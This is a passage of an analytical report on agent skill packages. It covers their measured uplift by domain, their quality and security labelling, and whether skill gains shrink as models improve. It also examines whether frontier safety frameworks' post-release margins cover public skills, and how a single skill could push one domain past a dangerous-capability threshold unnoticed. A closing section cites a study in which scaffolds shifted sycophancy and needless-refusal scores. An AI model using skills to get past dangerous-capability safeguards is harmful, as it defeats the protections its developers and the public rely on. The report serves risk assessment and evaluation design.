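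None of these counts shows what share of skills language models wrote. Ling and colleagues suspect automatic publishing from shared templates, because some names appear more than 100 times on skills.sh. SkillsBench's maintainers ran an AI-text detector on the task instructions but didn't require the skills to pass it, so the share is unclear there too. It matters because skills written by models often repeat what models already know. If models wrote most public skills, a large number of authors would add much less expertise than it seems.

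Installs are concentrated on a few skills. Most skills on ClawHub have between 30 and 60 downloads, and fewer than 10% have more than 1,000. On skills.sh, web search makes up 1.4% of the listings but averages 1,268 installs per skill, compared with 114 for infrastructure, the largest category. Web search gets about 12% of all installs, calculated by multiplying each category's listings by its average installs. Ling and colleagues think that few people publish search skills because these skills need reliable connections to outside services and regular upkeep.

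Most users therefore get their help from a small number of popular skills. The rest matter mainly to people with unusual jobs, if they or their agents can find the right skill. Installs are also a poor measure of benefit. Users may forget a skill after installing it, and Li's survey cites a benchmark in which agents often used skills but gained little from them.

### Gains and supply by domain

The uneven supply of skills would matter less if skills were most plentiful where they help most. The table lists the average gain in each SkillsBench domain next to the closest skills.sh category. Ling and colleagues used a language model to sort 40,285 skills.sh listings into these categories by name and description. The two classifications differ, so the matches are approximate.

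| SkillsBench domain | Tasks | Without skills | With skills | Gain | Closest category on skills.sh | Share of listings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 14 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 28.8 pp | Academic search | 2.7% |
| Media and content production | 5 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 24.1 pp | Content creation | 12.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 18.9 pp | Part of debugging and analysis | under 13.2% |
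| Industrial and physical systems | 14 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 15.7 pp | None | |
| Finance and economics | 9 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 14.2 pp | None | |
| Office work | 14 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 12.6 pp | Productivity tools | 11.3% |
| Software engineering | 16 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 11.6 pp | Software engineering | 54.7% |
| Mathematics and operations research | 8 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 9.7 pp | Maths and calculation | 0.9% |

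Software engineering has more than half of the listings but the second-smallest gain, while natural science has few listings and the largest gain. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to what models learn in training. Models are trained on a great deal of code and already have good tools for it, but their training includes much less about specialised procedures such as processing scientific signals.

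The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. Mathematics has few skills and gains the least, while content creation has a fair number and gains a lot. The media and cybersecurity figures come from only five and seven tasks, and Li and colleagues treat them as descriptive.

Li and colleagues' own sample of the public pool shows a similar tilt. Tools (such as command-line programs) account for 22.4% of about a million category labels, business for 17.0% and general software development for 14.3%. Research, lifestyle, databases and blockchain together account for 6.9%.

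The tilt towards software has a modest direct effect on the average. If people did each kind of work in proportion to the number of listings for it, and every skill helped as much as the curated ones in its domain, the average gain would be about 14.6 points instead of 16.6. This estimate uses the matches in the table, and the overall average for listings without a match. The effect on coverage is probably larger, because another infrastructure skill is likely to repeat existing public advice, while the first good skill in a neglected field adds something new. SkillCorpus, for example, had gaps in mathematics and finance. The number of skills could therefore grow quickly while average uplift grows slowly.

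A sudden jump in one field is still possible. Even 2.7% of the listings on skills.sh amounts to 1,083 skills, and a task may need only one good one. The 66.7-point gain on the flood-risk task adds less than one point to the average over all 87 tasks, so it is easy to miss in the average. The total number of skills also can't be used to predict which field will improve next, because that depends on which specialist decides to publish.

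### A few tasks account for much of the gain

Gains can differ as much within a domain as between domains. On SkillsBench, the task that gained most was about caching requests to a language model, and its pass rate rose from 1.9% to 94.4%. It belongs to software engineering, where the average gain was only 11.6 points. That task contributes 5.8 of those points, and the other 15 software tasks gained about 6.2 points on average.

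The score on another software task, translating a program from Python to Scala, fell by 1.9 points. That is a net loss of one run in 54, so it may be chance, but Li and colleagues think the skill's general recipe displaced a better approach that models used without it. A forecast of an 11.6-point gain would have been far too low for the caching task and too high for the translation task.

The cybersecurity average is even less typical of its tasks. Two of the ten most improved tasks, on detecting intrusions and auditing software dependencies, appear to belong to that domain. They gained 81.5 and 59.3 points, a sum greater than the 132 points that all seven cybersecurity tasks gained combined. If both do belong there, the other five did slightly worse with skills on average. The natural science average depends less on single tasks. Four of the ten most improved tasks concern floods, proteins,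 earthquakes and lakes. If they belong to natural science, they supply about 63% of its gain, and the other ten science tasks still gained about 15 points each on average.

The 64 benchmark tasks that were neither in the top ten nor among those that got worse gained about 13 points on average. At least eight tasks went from a pass rate below 5% to one above 50%, which shows more clearly than the average what agents could newly do. The average is a better summary for a general technique such as chain of thought, which Davidson and colleagues expected to help with many kinds of work, than for a collection of narrow ones.

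### How many skills are good enough to use?

A large pool of skills helps less than its size suggests if many of them are poor. Public skills averaged 6.2 out of 12 on Li and colleagues' quality scale, with a standard deviation of 2.8, and about three-quarters fell short of the 9 points that the benchmark required. The scale measures how well a skill is written, and a clear, specific skill can still give wrong advice.

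Most skills are also very simple. Of the 767,430 that Li and colleagues downloaded, 59.9% are a single SKILL.md file and 86.4% have five files or fewer. Markdown files make up 51.7% of all files, and Python files only 6.9%. Having little or no code limits some skills, because two of the ten largest gains on SkillsBench came from scripts with settings already known to work. But simplicity is often an advantage, since the tasks with the longest documentation gained least there.

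Publishing may encourage authors to take more care. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) compares skills in central collections with ones that developers keep for personal use. The typical published SKILL.md has 1,678 tokens and 19 headings, compared with 1,114 tokens and 13 headings for the typical personal one. More structure doesn't guarantee better advice, however. *From Anatomy to Smells* (Hong, 2026) collected recommendations for writing skills from 29 sources and checked real files against them. More than 99% broke at least one recommendation, and authors rarely fixed the faults later. Breaking one of so many recommendations may do little harm, so this result is weaker evidence of poor quality than the scores.

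Security is a further limit. *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* reports that ClawHub's safety labels mark more than 30% of the registry's skills (over 9,000) as suspicious or malicious. That share stayed fairly steady as the registry grew, and many other skills had no verdict.

This does not mean that 30% of the skills are attacks. Most labels come from an automated scanner called VT and from a language model, and the model judged harmless about 20% of the skills that VT had flagged. Only about 600 flagged skills have a label that gives a specific reason. Many of the publishers with the most flagged skills are companies that mean no harm and rank high largely because they publish a lot. A skill that runs commands or contacts outside services can look dangerous even when its purpose is ordinary. When Wang and colleagues built SkillCorpus, their combined safety and licence check removed fewer than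 5% of the skills remaining at that stage, so the share that counts as unsafe depends heavily on the source and the test.

Ling and colleagues instead assessed what each skill on skills.sh could do in the worst case. They had a language model read each skill's full text and rated 9% of all skills, and 14% of those for software engineering, as critical risks, such as skills that can run any command or handle passwords. Because the ratings measure potential damage, a useful skill that does what it claims can still get the worst one.

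Descriptions may give an agent little help in avoiding risky skills. The ClawHub researchers trained simple classifiers to predict a skill's risk label from what its author submitted, using a set in which half the skills were risky. The best classifier was right 72.6% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 70.1% without the skill's main document but rose to 72.8% without the short summary. The rise is small, but the researchers suspect that some risky skills have harmless-looking summaries. Before an agent chooses a skill, a harness normally shows it only a similar short description.

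Quality and security together could rule out most of the pool for a careful user. If a quarter of skills are good enough for SkillsBench, 70% have no warning label and the two are unrelated, about 18% pass both tests. This is a rough estimate, because the two figures come from different collections and neither test is reliable. It also estimates what people would be willing to install, not what an agent could do with the pool, since a flagged skill may work well and users can install it despite the warning.

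## Do the gains last when better models arrive?

An older model keeps its gains from skills and scaffolds after its successor appears, because its weights haven't changed. But if new models learn in training what these additions used to supply, the same additions will help each new generation less.

### Two views of scaffolds

Some builders expect scaffolds to lose value as models improve. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, Land (2026) describes a system that led that puzzle benchmark early in the year. He predicts that its lead over the best single model it uses will shrink, because a new release sometimes nearly doubles a model's score and newer models were already approaching his system's score at a fraction of its cost. He also found that two established techniques, prescribing a reasoning template and repeatedly refining one answer, made his system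 worse. *Task-CoEvolve* takes a similar view after ten modified harnesses failed to improve a strong model's score.

The opposing view is that each new model makes new scaffolds worthwhile. Land partly agrees, since he expects his design to score higher with stronger models. *AI co-mathematician* (2026), a paper on Google's agent system for research mathematicians, credits the system's gains to parallel lines of investigation, required reviews and tools. On a geometric tiling problem, the system converted the core of the question into a standard logical form and ran an existing solver on it. Google's models alone attempted a purely theoretical solution, which was much harder. On another problem, a literature search tool found the exact theorem statements the system needed. Without that tool, the models tried more general theorems and couldn't match them to the problem.

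Both views may be right about different parts of a scaffold. Better training can make a model reason well enough to need fewer attempts and less checking, but it can't give the model a file system or access to a paper published last week. The gains from parts that make up for weak reasoning should therefore shrink sooner than the gains from parts that provide access to files, programs and documents.

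### Two scaffolds that newer systems overtook

Two cases from 2026 look like strong evidence that gains from scaffolds don't last. The table includes the underlying model's score without the scaffold, to show how much the scaffold added.

| Benchmark | Model alone | With the scaffold | Gain | Later system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.2, 52.9% | Land's system, 72.9% (February 3) | 20.0 pp | Upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think, 84.6% (days later) |
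| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19% | AI co-mathematician, 48% (May) | 29 pp | GPT-6 Astra, 97.6% (September, corrected problems) |

Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The solver gets two guesses. Land's system collects up to 29 attempts per puzzle from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, which treat the puzzle as text, an image or a programming task. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the attempts and the reasoning behind them, and each picks two answers. This works better than a majority vote because the most common answer is often wrong on the hardest puzzles.

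The system solved 42% of the puzzles that GPT-5.2 failed on its own, but raised the cost per puzzle from $1.90 to $38.99. Some of the gain comes from mixing models, since eight of the 29 attempts come from Gemini and Claude. Land also compares his result with a "standalone" 54.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, but the leaderboard lists that score under Poetiq, which had put its own refinement scaffold around the model.

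Land's lead lasted only days after the announcement, but he had submitted the system on December 15, seven weeks earlier. Deep Think also probably does much more computing for each answer than an ordinary model, since its preview version, which scored 45.1%, cost $77.16 per puzzle, twice as much as Land's system. Google may have built a search like Land's into Deep Think itself.

Neither score shows whether Land's design still adds anything. Finding out would require running it with the newer model. Deep Think already scores 84.6%, so the design could add at most 15.4 points, less than the 20 it added to GPT-5.2.

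FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems. Epoch AI entered the problems into the AI co-mathematician, so the developers never saw them. The system solved 23 of 48, including three that no earlier system had solved. The 29-point gain overstates what the scaffold did for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because Epoch's standard harness limits the tokens a model can use, while the AI co-mathematician had no such limit and up to 48 hours. It could also call Gemini Deep Think. On Google's own set of 100 problems, however, it also outscored a single call to Deep Think.

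Four months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 98%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. But Epoch had corrected the problems in the meantime. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that Epoch found errors in 42% of the 350 problems in Tiers 1 to 4, revised 135 and removed 12. An earlier, AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. If a third of the 48 problems had an error that made a correct answer count as wrong, the AI co-mathematician could have scored at most 32, and its 23 would be 72% of that. This is still well below Astra's score, but much closer than 48%.

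Astra scores within two or three points of the maximum on this tier, so the tier can't show whether scaffolding still helps the model on harder problems. On ARC-AGI-3, changing the harness still made a large difference to Astra's score.

### Skill gains from one model version to the next

On SkillsBench, stronger models did not always gain less from skills. GPT-5.5, which scored highest without skills, gained 15.8 points from them in OpenHands, close to the average for all 18 model-harness pairs. In the same harness, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 8.4 points, down from 11.1 for its predecessor, Opus 4.7, which may mean the newer Opus needs skills less.

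Other tests also allow comparisons between model versions. Vals AI reran SkillsBench with more recent models, and *Opus 4.8 tops the LLM leaderboard with 95% on skill evals* (Maple, 2026) reports Tessl's test of 11 software engineering skills. Tessl sells tools for working with skills, and its test used three language models to score each answer. The normalized gains are calculated from the scores in each test.

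| Older and newer model | Tested by | Gain from skills | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 → 4.8 | Li and colleagues | 11.1 → 8.4 pp | 19% → 16% |
| MiniMax M2.7 → M3 | Li and colleagues | 16.8 → 23.3 pp | 21% → 33% |
| Grok 4.3 → 4.6 | Vals AI | 21.3 → 17.6 pp | 26% → 28% |
| GPT-5.3 → GPT-5.5 | Maple | 18.4 → 13.9 pp | 53% → 57% |
| Composer 2 → 2.5 | Maple | 15.4 → 13.1 pp | 60% → 62% |
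| Claude Opus 4.7 → 4.8 | Maple | 12.6 → 14.0 pp | 66% → 74% |

The gain in points fell in four of the six comparisons, but the normalized gain rose in five. Most newer models start with higher scores, so a skill has fewer failures to fix. In Maple's test, GPT-5.3 scored 65.5% without skills and GPT-5.5 scored 75.5%. Opus 4.8 already scored 99% without one skill for checking code for style errors, and adding the skill didn't change its score.

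On SkillsBench, the gain from skills fell by 2.7 points between the two Opus models. Chance can explain a fall this small, because the difference between two gains has a margin of error of up to about 12 points. The fall can't be a ceiling effect, since Opus 4.8 still failed more than half of its runs without skills. Maple found that the gain rose for the same two models, but Tessl has an interest in showing that skills help. One of its judges, Opus 4.7, had also earlier marked its own work more generously than the other judges did.

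The fit between model and harness also matters more here than the model's version, since Opus 4.7 gained 7.1 points more from skills in Claude Code than in OpenHands. Li and colleagues ran Opus 4.8 only in OpenHands, so their results don't show whether it would gain more or less than Opus 4.7 in Claude Code.

Across all 18 pairs, the pass rate without skills and the gain from them are almost uncorrelated (about −0.03). Without Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the weakest model, the correlation is about −0.3, which could easily arise by chance with 17 pairs.

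One likely reason is that a model has to be capable enough to follow a skill, but not so capable that it doesn't need it. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) found that the same skills added between 4.6 and 19.5 points across nine model-harness pairs. In a comparison of a GPT model with a Qwen model, the stronger one gained more in all three harnesses. A procedure that one model follows easily can hinder another. Better models can therefore make some skills useful for the first time and others unnecessary.

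The choice of benchmark tasks could also make gains appear to shrink. BenchFlow's *SkillsBench v1.1* states the aim of building tasks on which the best models score below 50%, and the maintainers rejected tasks on which skills made no difference. They could judge this only with the models available at the time. The benchmark therefore keeps tasks that later models solve without help, but may lack tasks that only later models could solve with a skill.

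For models released since June 2026, the evidence is incomplete. Vals AI's results, updated on November 19, show gains for only ten of 36 entries, including Grok 4.6 (17.6 points) and Gemini 3.7 Flash (21.0) but not Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-5.6. With skills, Opus 4.8 scored 59.2%, Opus 5 60.4% and Fable 5.1 61.6%. If the newer models do much better than Opus 4.8 without skills, their gains must be smaller, but without their unaided scores this is only a guess. Comparing them with Li and colleagues' figures doesn't help, because Claude Sonnet 4.6's gain differed between the two tests, at 13.6 points in one and 21.2 in the other.

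### The model learns the procedure

A skill stops helping a model that has learned the skill's content in training. A gain of zero doesn't prove this has happened, since the model may instead fail both with and without the skill. In *Beyond Gain*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), who also built SkillCorpus, tried to tell the two cases apart.

The researchers had a language model write a task for each skill that required the skill's content without revealing it. Another model then attempted the task three times without the skill. If it scored at least 80% on the parts that depended on the skill's content, they counted the skill as internalized, meaning the model could do without it. They trusted a high score only if the skill improved some other model's score on the task, because otherwise the task might be easy.

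Of the 59 SkillsBench skills that passed these checks, Qwen3.6-27B had internalized 18. Deleting those 18 did not detectably change its average benchmark score, while deleting every skill lowered it by 19.1 points. However, only 17 of the 81 tasks used one of those 18 skills, so the test could have missed an average loss of up to about 11 points on those tasks.

Wang and colleagues also tested a random sample of public skills. The same small model did not need 26.4% of the 844 skills with valid tests. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers had excluded skills whose tasks were too easy for the model.

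In these results, the skills a stronger model needed were not roughly a subset of those a weaker one needed, as they would be if models simply absorbed more skills as they got stronger. Tests on four models gave contradictory verdicts on 37% of the skills, far more than random variation between runs would produce. Overall model strength explained only 0.4% of the variation in unaided scores, while the particular match between model and skill explained 15%. *Before the Next Rollout* (2026) similarly found that updating a model changed how useful its skills were, even though nobody had edited them.

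Developers can also deliberately train a model to absorb a skill. Some training methods give the model a skill, then withdraw it once the model does as well without it. Public skills are easy to use this way because developers can download them.

Content that rarely appears in training data is harder for new models to absorb. In Maple's test, Opus 4.8 gained the most from a skill for Snipgrapher, an obscure tool that turns code snippets into images. The model scored 58% without the skill and 94% with it. Private rules and a team's preferences are also hard to absorb. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) argues that strong models can now complete so many tasks that the important question is whether they do them the way the user wants. In its example, an agent without the skill listed the models on a public site, but not with the command the skill's author wanted. Such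 a skill may still be useful to its author even if it doesn't raise the pass rate on a test that accepts either command.

### A product builds the skill in

A company can include a popular skill in its own agent. Li and colleagues treat skills that come with a scaffold as part of it and count only those supplied with each task. If a company added a good spreadsheet skill to its product, the agent's score "without skills" would rise, and a similar public skill would add little. Users would still have the ability, but the gain would count toward the scaffold.

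Makers of other software can do the same. The public repository of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, now includes skills for some of the library's maintenance work. An agent working in the repository has them without anyone searching a registry.

Companies have the most reason to include skills that many customers want, such as web search. They are unlikely to include a skill for flood analysis or one firm's expenses workbook, so gains from narrow skills should be less likely to disappear this way.

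### The tool changes

A skill can also lose its value when the software it describes changes. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) studied 105 new releases of 57 software projects, mostly fast-moving AI tools. Its researchers built a set of skills for the older version of each project and marked the lines that the new release had made wrong. Every release made some lines out of date, with a median of 92 per release. The skills still loaded normally, so nothing warned an agent that their advice was wrong.

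The researchers chose releases likely to affect skills, so the results don't show how often ordinary releases do. They also didn't test how much the outdated lines would harm an agent's work.

They did test whether agents could repair the skills, giving each agent the old skills and the full list of code changes. The score combined the share of outdated lines that the agent changed with the share of its changes that were needed. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the six models, at 69.7%, and the weakest scored 29.9%. GPT-5.4 changed 74.6% of the outdated lines, but nearly half of its edits were to lines that were not outdated.

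Rewriting skills without evidence of what needs fixing can make them worse. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), six models repeatedly rewrote skills without seeing how well they worked. The pass rate on SkillsBench fell by an average of 7.1 points after one rewrite. After thirty, every agent scored 10.3 to 23.0 points lower than with the original skill. By contrast, agents that rewrote skills after a practice attempt on Terminal-Bench improved their scores.

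A skill that avoids one way of losing its value is often exposed to another. The Log-Pearson Type III distribution for flood analysis won't go out of date soon, but it is a standard method that models can learn in training. Instructions for the latest release of a software library are new to the model, but the next release may make them wrong. *Repo2Skill-Evo* measured the benefit of skills in ten projects. On a ten-point scale, GPT-5.4 gained 3.98 points where it had done worst without skills and 1.61 where it had done best. The skills that help most may therefore also need the most upkeep.

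Most of these problems don't apply to a firm's cost codes, but public skills are unlikely to include them. The most durable public skills are probably those for obscure tools and specialised data sources that change slowly.

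## Can safety margins set with scaffolds in mind cover public skills?

A developer can test a model only with the scaffolds and skills that exist at the time. Suppose a company releases a model because tests show it can't give much help to someone trying to make a weapon or break into a computer network. Six months later the weights are the same, but people have better scaffolds and many more skills, so the result may no longer hold.

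Companies can prepare for capability gains after a model's release by leaving a safety margin. Almost all the evidence on how wide the margin should be comes from prompts, tools and scaffolds. A margin based on that evidence would also cover public skills if skills raised scores by similar amounts and spread the gains similarly across tasks.

### A buffer for later gains

Davidson and colleagues recommend treating the result of a dangerous-capability test as a lower bound, because later enhancements may raise it, perhaps by a lot. They advise developers to run these tests with the best enhancements available. Developers could also add a buffer by applying protections, such as restricted access, at a lower level of ability than the one they consider dangerous.

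A developer can build in a buffer by scoring the test generously. Anthropic's 2023 policy, which Davidson and colleagues give as an example, counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of its attempts, and the model reached the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks. A model that succeeds one time in ten is not a reliable helper, so this rule brings in protections early. If a better scaffold later raises the success rate from 10% to 40%, the developer has already counted the task as passed.

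The 10% rule works when a later gain builds on partial success, but skills can also help with tasks that a model never completes alone. On four SkillsBench tasks, agents never succeeded without skills but usually did with curated ones. The rule would have counted all four as failures, with no early warning of the later gain. However, these were ordinary tasks with hand-picked skills, and a developer would need to miss many such tasks to misjudge a whole domain.

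Davidson and colleagues also suggest that developers may need a smaller buffer if they monitor how people use a model after release. A company that hosts its own model can analyse inputs and outputs, and restrict features or access when somebody builds a risky enhancement. Monitoring could work for skills too, because the host can see a skill's text in the model's context. It doesn't work once the weights are public or stolen. Lifland and colleagues therefore argue that any risk assessment of releasing or losing a model's weights should account for later enhancements.

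### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, took effect in September 2023 and included a fixed sixfold "scaling buffer". If outside work improves a given model about tenfold a year in compute terms, as Lifland and colleagues roughly estimated, it would use up that buffer in about nine months, or about sixteen and six months at their low and high rates. The policy at the time called for new tests every three months, so the buffer should have held on an average task, even if further training used up part of it. But a single skill could use up the whole buffer in a day on the one task it was written for.

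A year later, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the policy and found that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. Its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew, but said it might need quantitative predictions in future. Some tests had also lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, although Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had greatly underestimated its models.

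The smoothness argument is weaker for skills, because how much skills help with a narrow task depends on whether somebody has written a good one, and that can change overnight.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the buffer with more general requirements. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), testers had to match the effort they expected from potential adversaries and informally estimate how further scaling and research would change the results. Anthropic explained that the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six months of accumulated enhancements, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test more often but less thoroughly.

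Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on July 8. Outside the change log, the policy doesn't mention a buffer, scaffolds or skills. Instead, it requires Anthropic to publish Risk Reports covering all its publicly deployed models every three to six months. Each report must present evidence about the models' abilities, assess the risk that remains after safeguards, and outline plans for monitoring that risk.

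A Risk Report could therefore discuss what new skills let an old model do, but the policy doesn't require it to. Anthropic must publish an extra analysis between reports when it releases a significantly more capable model, or when it decides a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks. A new skill for an existing model meets neither condition. Each report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, so a skill that appears just after that date might go unexamined for about seven months.

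Unlike a fixed sixfold allowance, a written argument can address a particular skill in a particular field, but only if the company thinks of the skill and reports what it finds. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by a research centre for AI policy, welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. The policy requires outside review only in limited cases, such as when a report on a model that can automate AI research leaves out important information.

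### What twelve companies' frameworks contain

Other companies have similar policies, usually called safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work at SaferAI, for which Lifland and colleagues made their forecast.

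One criterion is whether a framework describes how the company accounts for post-training enhancements when it assesses a model's abilities. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention this, 25% means partial treatment with little detail, and 50% means decent treatment with important gaps. The table shows this score beside three others that matter for later gains. They cover whether testers try as hard as a real attacker would, how often they repeat the tests, and whether the company tracks outside changes that raise the risk.

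| Company | Later enhancements | Effort in testing | Frequency of tests | Outside changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 50% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Meta | 25% | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| NVIDIA | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| G42 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Amazon | 0% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
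| Magic | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No company scored above 50% on later enhancements, and half scored zero. Microsoft earned its 50% by promising to repeat its tests at least twice a year to see how much fine-tuning and better "tooling" have added. Tooling could include skills, but that isn't clear. Anthropic earned its 50% for taking widely accessible enhancements into account in version 2.2 of its policy. Version 3.0 came out after the assessment period had closed, and the current policy no longer contains such a provision.

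Tests can detect the gains from a skill published after a model's release only if testers repeat them and use the skill, so doing well on one criterion doesn't make up for failing the other. OpenAI's framework describes the most thorough methods for drawing out a model's abilities but sets no schedule for repeating the tests. Naver, a South Korean internet company, commits to testing every three months or whenever performance has increased sixfold, but its framework doesn't address matching an attacker's effort.

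The last column comes closest to tracking the public pool. Stelling and colleagues give improved scaffolding as an example of an outside change that companies should watch, but ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. Google DeepMind got 50% for considering evidence other than tests of the model, including its own progress in speeding up machine-learning research. That evidence is about the company, not what the public has added to its models. Google DeepMind's framework also allows it to update its safeguards after monitoring a released model, but only "if deemed necessary".

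These scores measure what companies have written down. A company may test more carefully than its framework promises, or fail to do what it promised. The scores also involve judgment, although two further researchers checked all of them for consistency. The criterion on later enhancements makes up less than 1% of a company's overall score under the assessment's published weights.

The wording matters more now that laws refer to these frameworks. Stelling and colleagues explain that companies can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set risk-management criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. It would be hard to fine a company for ignoring later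 capability gains if it has promised nothing about them.

### A worked example of a margin

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer tests a model in five dangerous domains and treats a pass rate of 50% in any of them as dangerous. It expects better scaffolds to add at most 10 points before the next test, so it releases the model without extra protections only if every domain scores 40% or less. The table shows the scores on release day and after three possible changes. In the first, every domain gains 8 points. In each of the other two, a strong skill adds 30 points in one domain while the rest gain 2.

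| Domain | Release day | Every domain gains 8 points | Strong skill in domain A | Strong skill in domain D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 23% | 45% | 17% |
| B | 20% | 28% | 22% | 22% |
| C | 25% | 33% | 27% | 27% |
| D | 30% | 38% | 32% | **60%** |
| E | 38% | 46% | 40% | 40% |
| Average gain | | 8.0 pp | 7.6 pp | 7.6 pp |

The average gain stays below the 10-point allowance in all three cases. The margin holds when every domain gains 8 points, even in domain E, which started closest to the danger level. It also holds when the strong skill is for domain A, because A started 35 points below that level, but it fails when the same skill is for domain D, which started only 20 points below. The average gain is smaller in that last case than in the first.

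A 30-point gain is plausible for a whole domain, since curated skills added nearly that much in natural science on SkillsBench.

The developer could widen the allowance to 30 points in every domain, but it would then have to add protections wherever a model scores above 20%. In this example, that means domains C, D and E, although only D became dangerous. Because the developer doesn't know in advance which domain will need the wider margin, covering the largest gain in a single domain means adding protections in others that don't need them.

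The result also depends on who uses the model. Claude Opus 4.6 kept only 30% of the gain from suitable skills when it had to find them in a large pool. At that rate, the 30-point skill would add 9 points, domain D would reach 39%, and the 10-point margin would hold. But someone who wants to cause harm in domain D can look for the skill, install it and tell the agent to use it. The uplift formula's discovery term would then be close to 100%, and the margin would fail again.

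### The case that margins are enough

The evidence suggests that a modest margin is enough for ordinary users. Public skills that nobody had picked for the task added three or four points for Opus 4.6, less than the eight points METR gained from a year of work on its scaffold. A margin that allowed for a similar year of scaffold work would also cover the gain from these skills.

Developers can also measure much of the gain from skills during testing, so that the margin doesn't have to cover it. Davidson and colleagues advise testing with the best available enhancements, and skills are easier to add than most, since a tester only has to copy a folder. For each dangerous domain, the developer could collect the strongest public skills, ask a specialist to write better ones, and tell the agent to load them all. In the example, domain D would then score 60% before release, and the developer would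 know to protect it. The margin would only have to cover future skills better than the specialist's.

Academic groups, benchmark maintainers and companies that sell tools ran the tests of skills described in earlier sections, and they used ordinary tasks. The same comparison, with and without skills, would also work for testing dangerous abilities. SkillsBench also shows that testers should repeat runs and check that the agent opened the skills, because agents ignored them in about a quarter of the runs that offered any.

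Many dangerous projects also consist of several steps, and a narrow skill may help with only one of them. Suppose an agent has to succeed at all five steps of a project, and it succeeds 90% of the time at three of them and 5% of the time at the other two. Its chance of finishing is about 0.2%. A skill that raises one of the weak steps to 80% increases that chance to only about 3%. Meta's framework defines its threat scenarios as chains of steps. One is an attack on a company's network that includes breaking in, finding sensitive data and copying it out.

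If only one of the five steps is weak, however, the same skill raises the agent's chance of finishing from about 3% to 52%. The margin is therefore safest for models that are far from completing a dangerous project. Developers can tell which case applies by testing each step separately as well as the whole project.

A margin also matters less where strong safeguards are already in place. Anthropic plans to maintain its existing protections against helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. These include classifiers, programs that check the model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. In these domains the company no longer relies on the model being too weak to help, so a new skill would be dangerous only if it also got past the safeguards.

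### The case that margins can fail

A safety margin for gains after a model's release lasts only a limited time. There is a rough yearly rate of gains from scaffolds but none for skills, so a developer who allows ten points for skills can't say whether that margin will last three months or three years.

The margin may also be small from the start. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating the work of junior AI researchers. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. If testers can't tell how far a model is from a threshold, they also can't tell how much improvement from skills would take it past that threshold.

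A safety margin that adds separate allowances for scaffolds and skills may also be too small. On SkillsBench, changing the harness and adding skills at the same time raised scores by more than the sum of the gains from each alone, though that could be chance. If the effect is real, testing scaffolds and skills separately would miss it, and a better scaffold released next year could increase the gain from skills that are already public.

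Nobody has the job of watching the public pool for skills that make a model dangerous. Registries mainly check for skills that could harm the people who install them, such as those that steal passwords. A skill that openly gives clear instructions for a dangerous procedure might pass. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues listed how to identify dangerous enhancements quickly as an open question. The pool has since grown to nearly 1.9 million distinct files on GitHub alone, too many for testers to try. They could, however, regularly search it for skills in the few domains they worry about and rerun their tests in those domains when a promising skill appears.

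Testers who do this should also recheck how the model behaves, because the program around it can change that too. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared six models with and without three scaffolds on tests of bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and needless refusals. A scaffold that split each question into pieces for several copies of the model lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points, partly because it removed the multiple-choice options from most of the pieces. On the sycophancy test, the same scaffold lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The study did not test skills, but they also change what the model reads before it answers.

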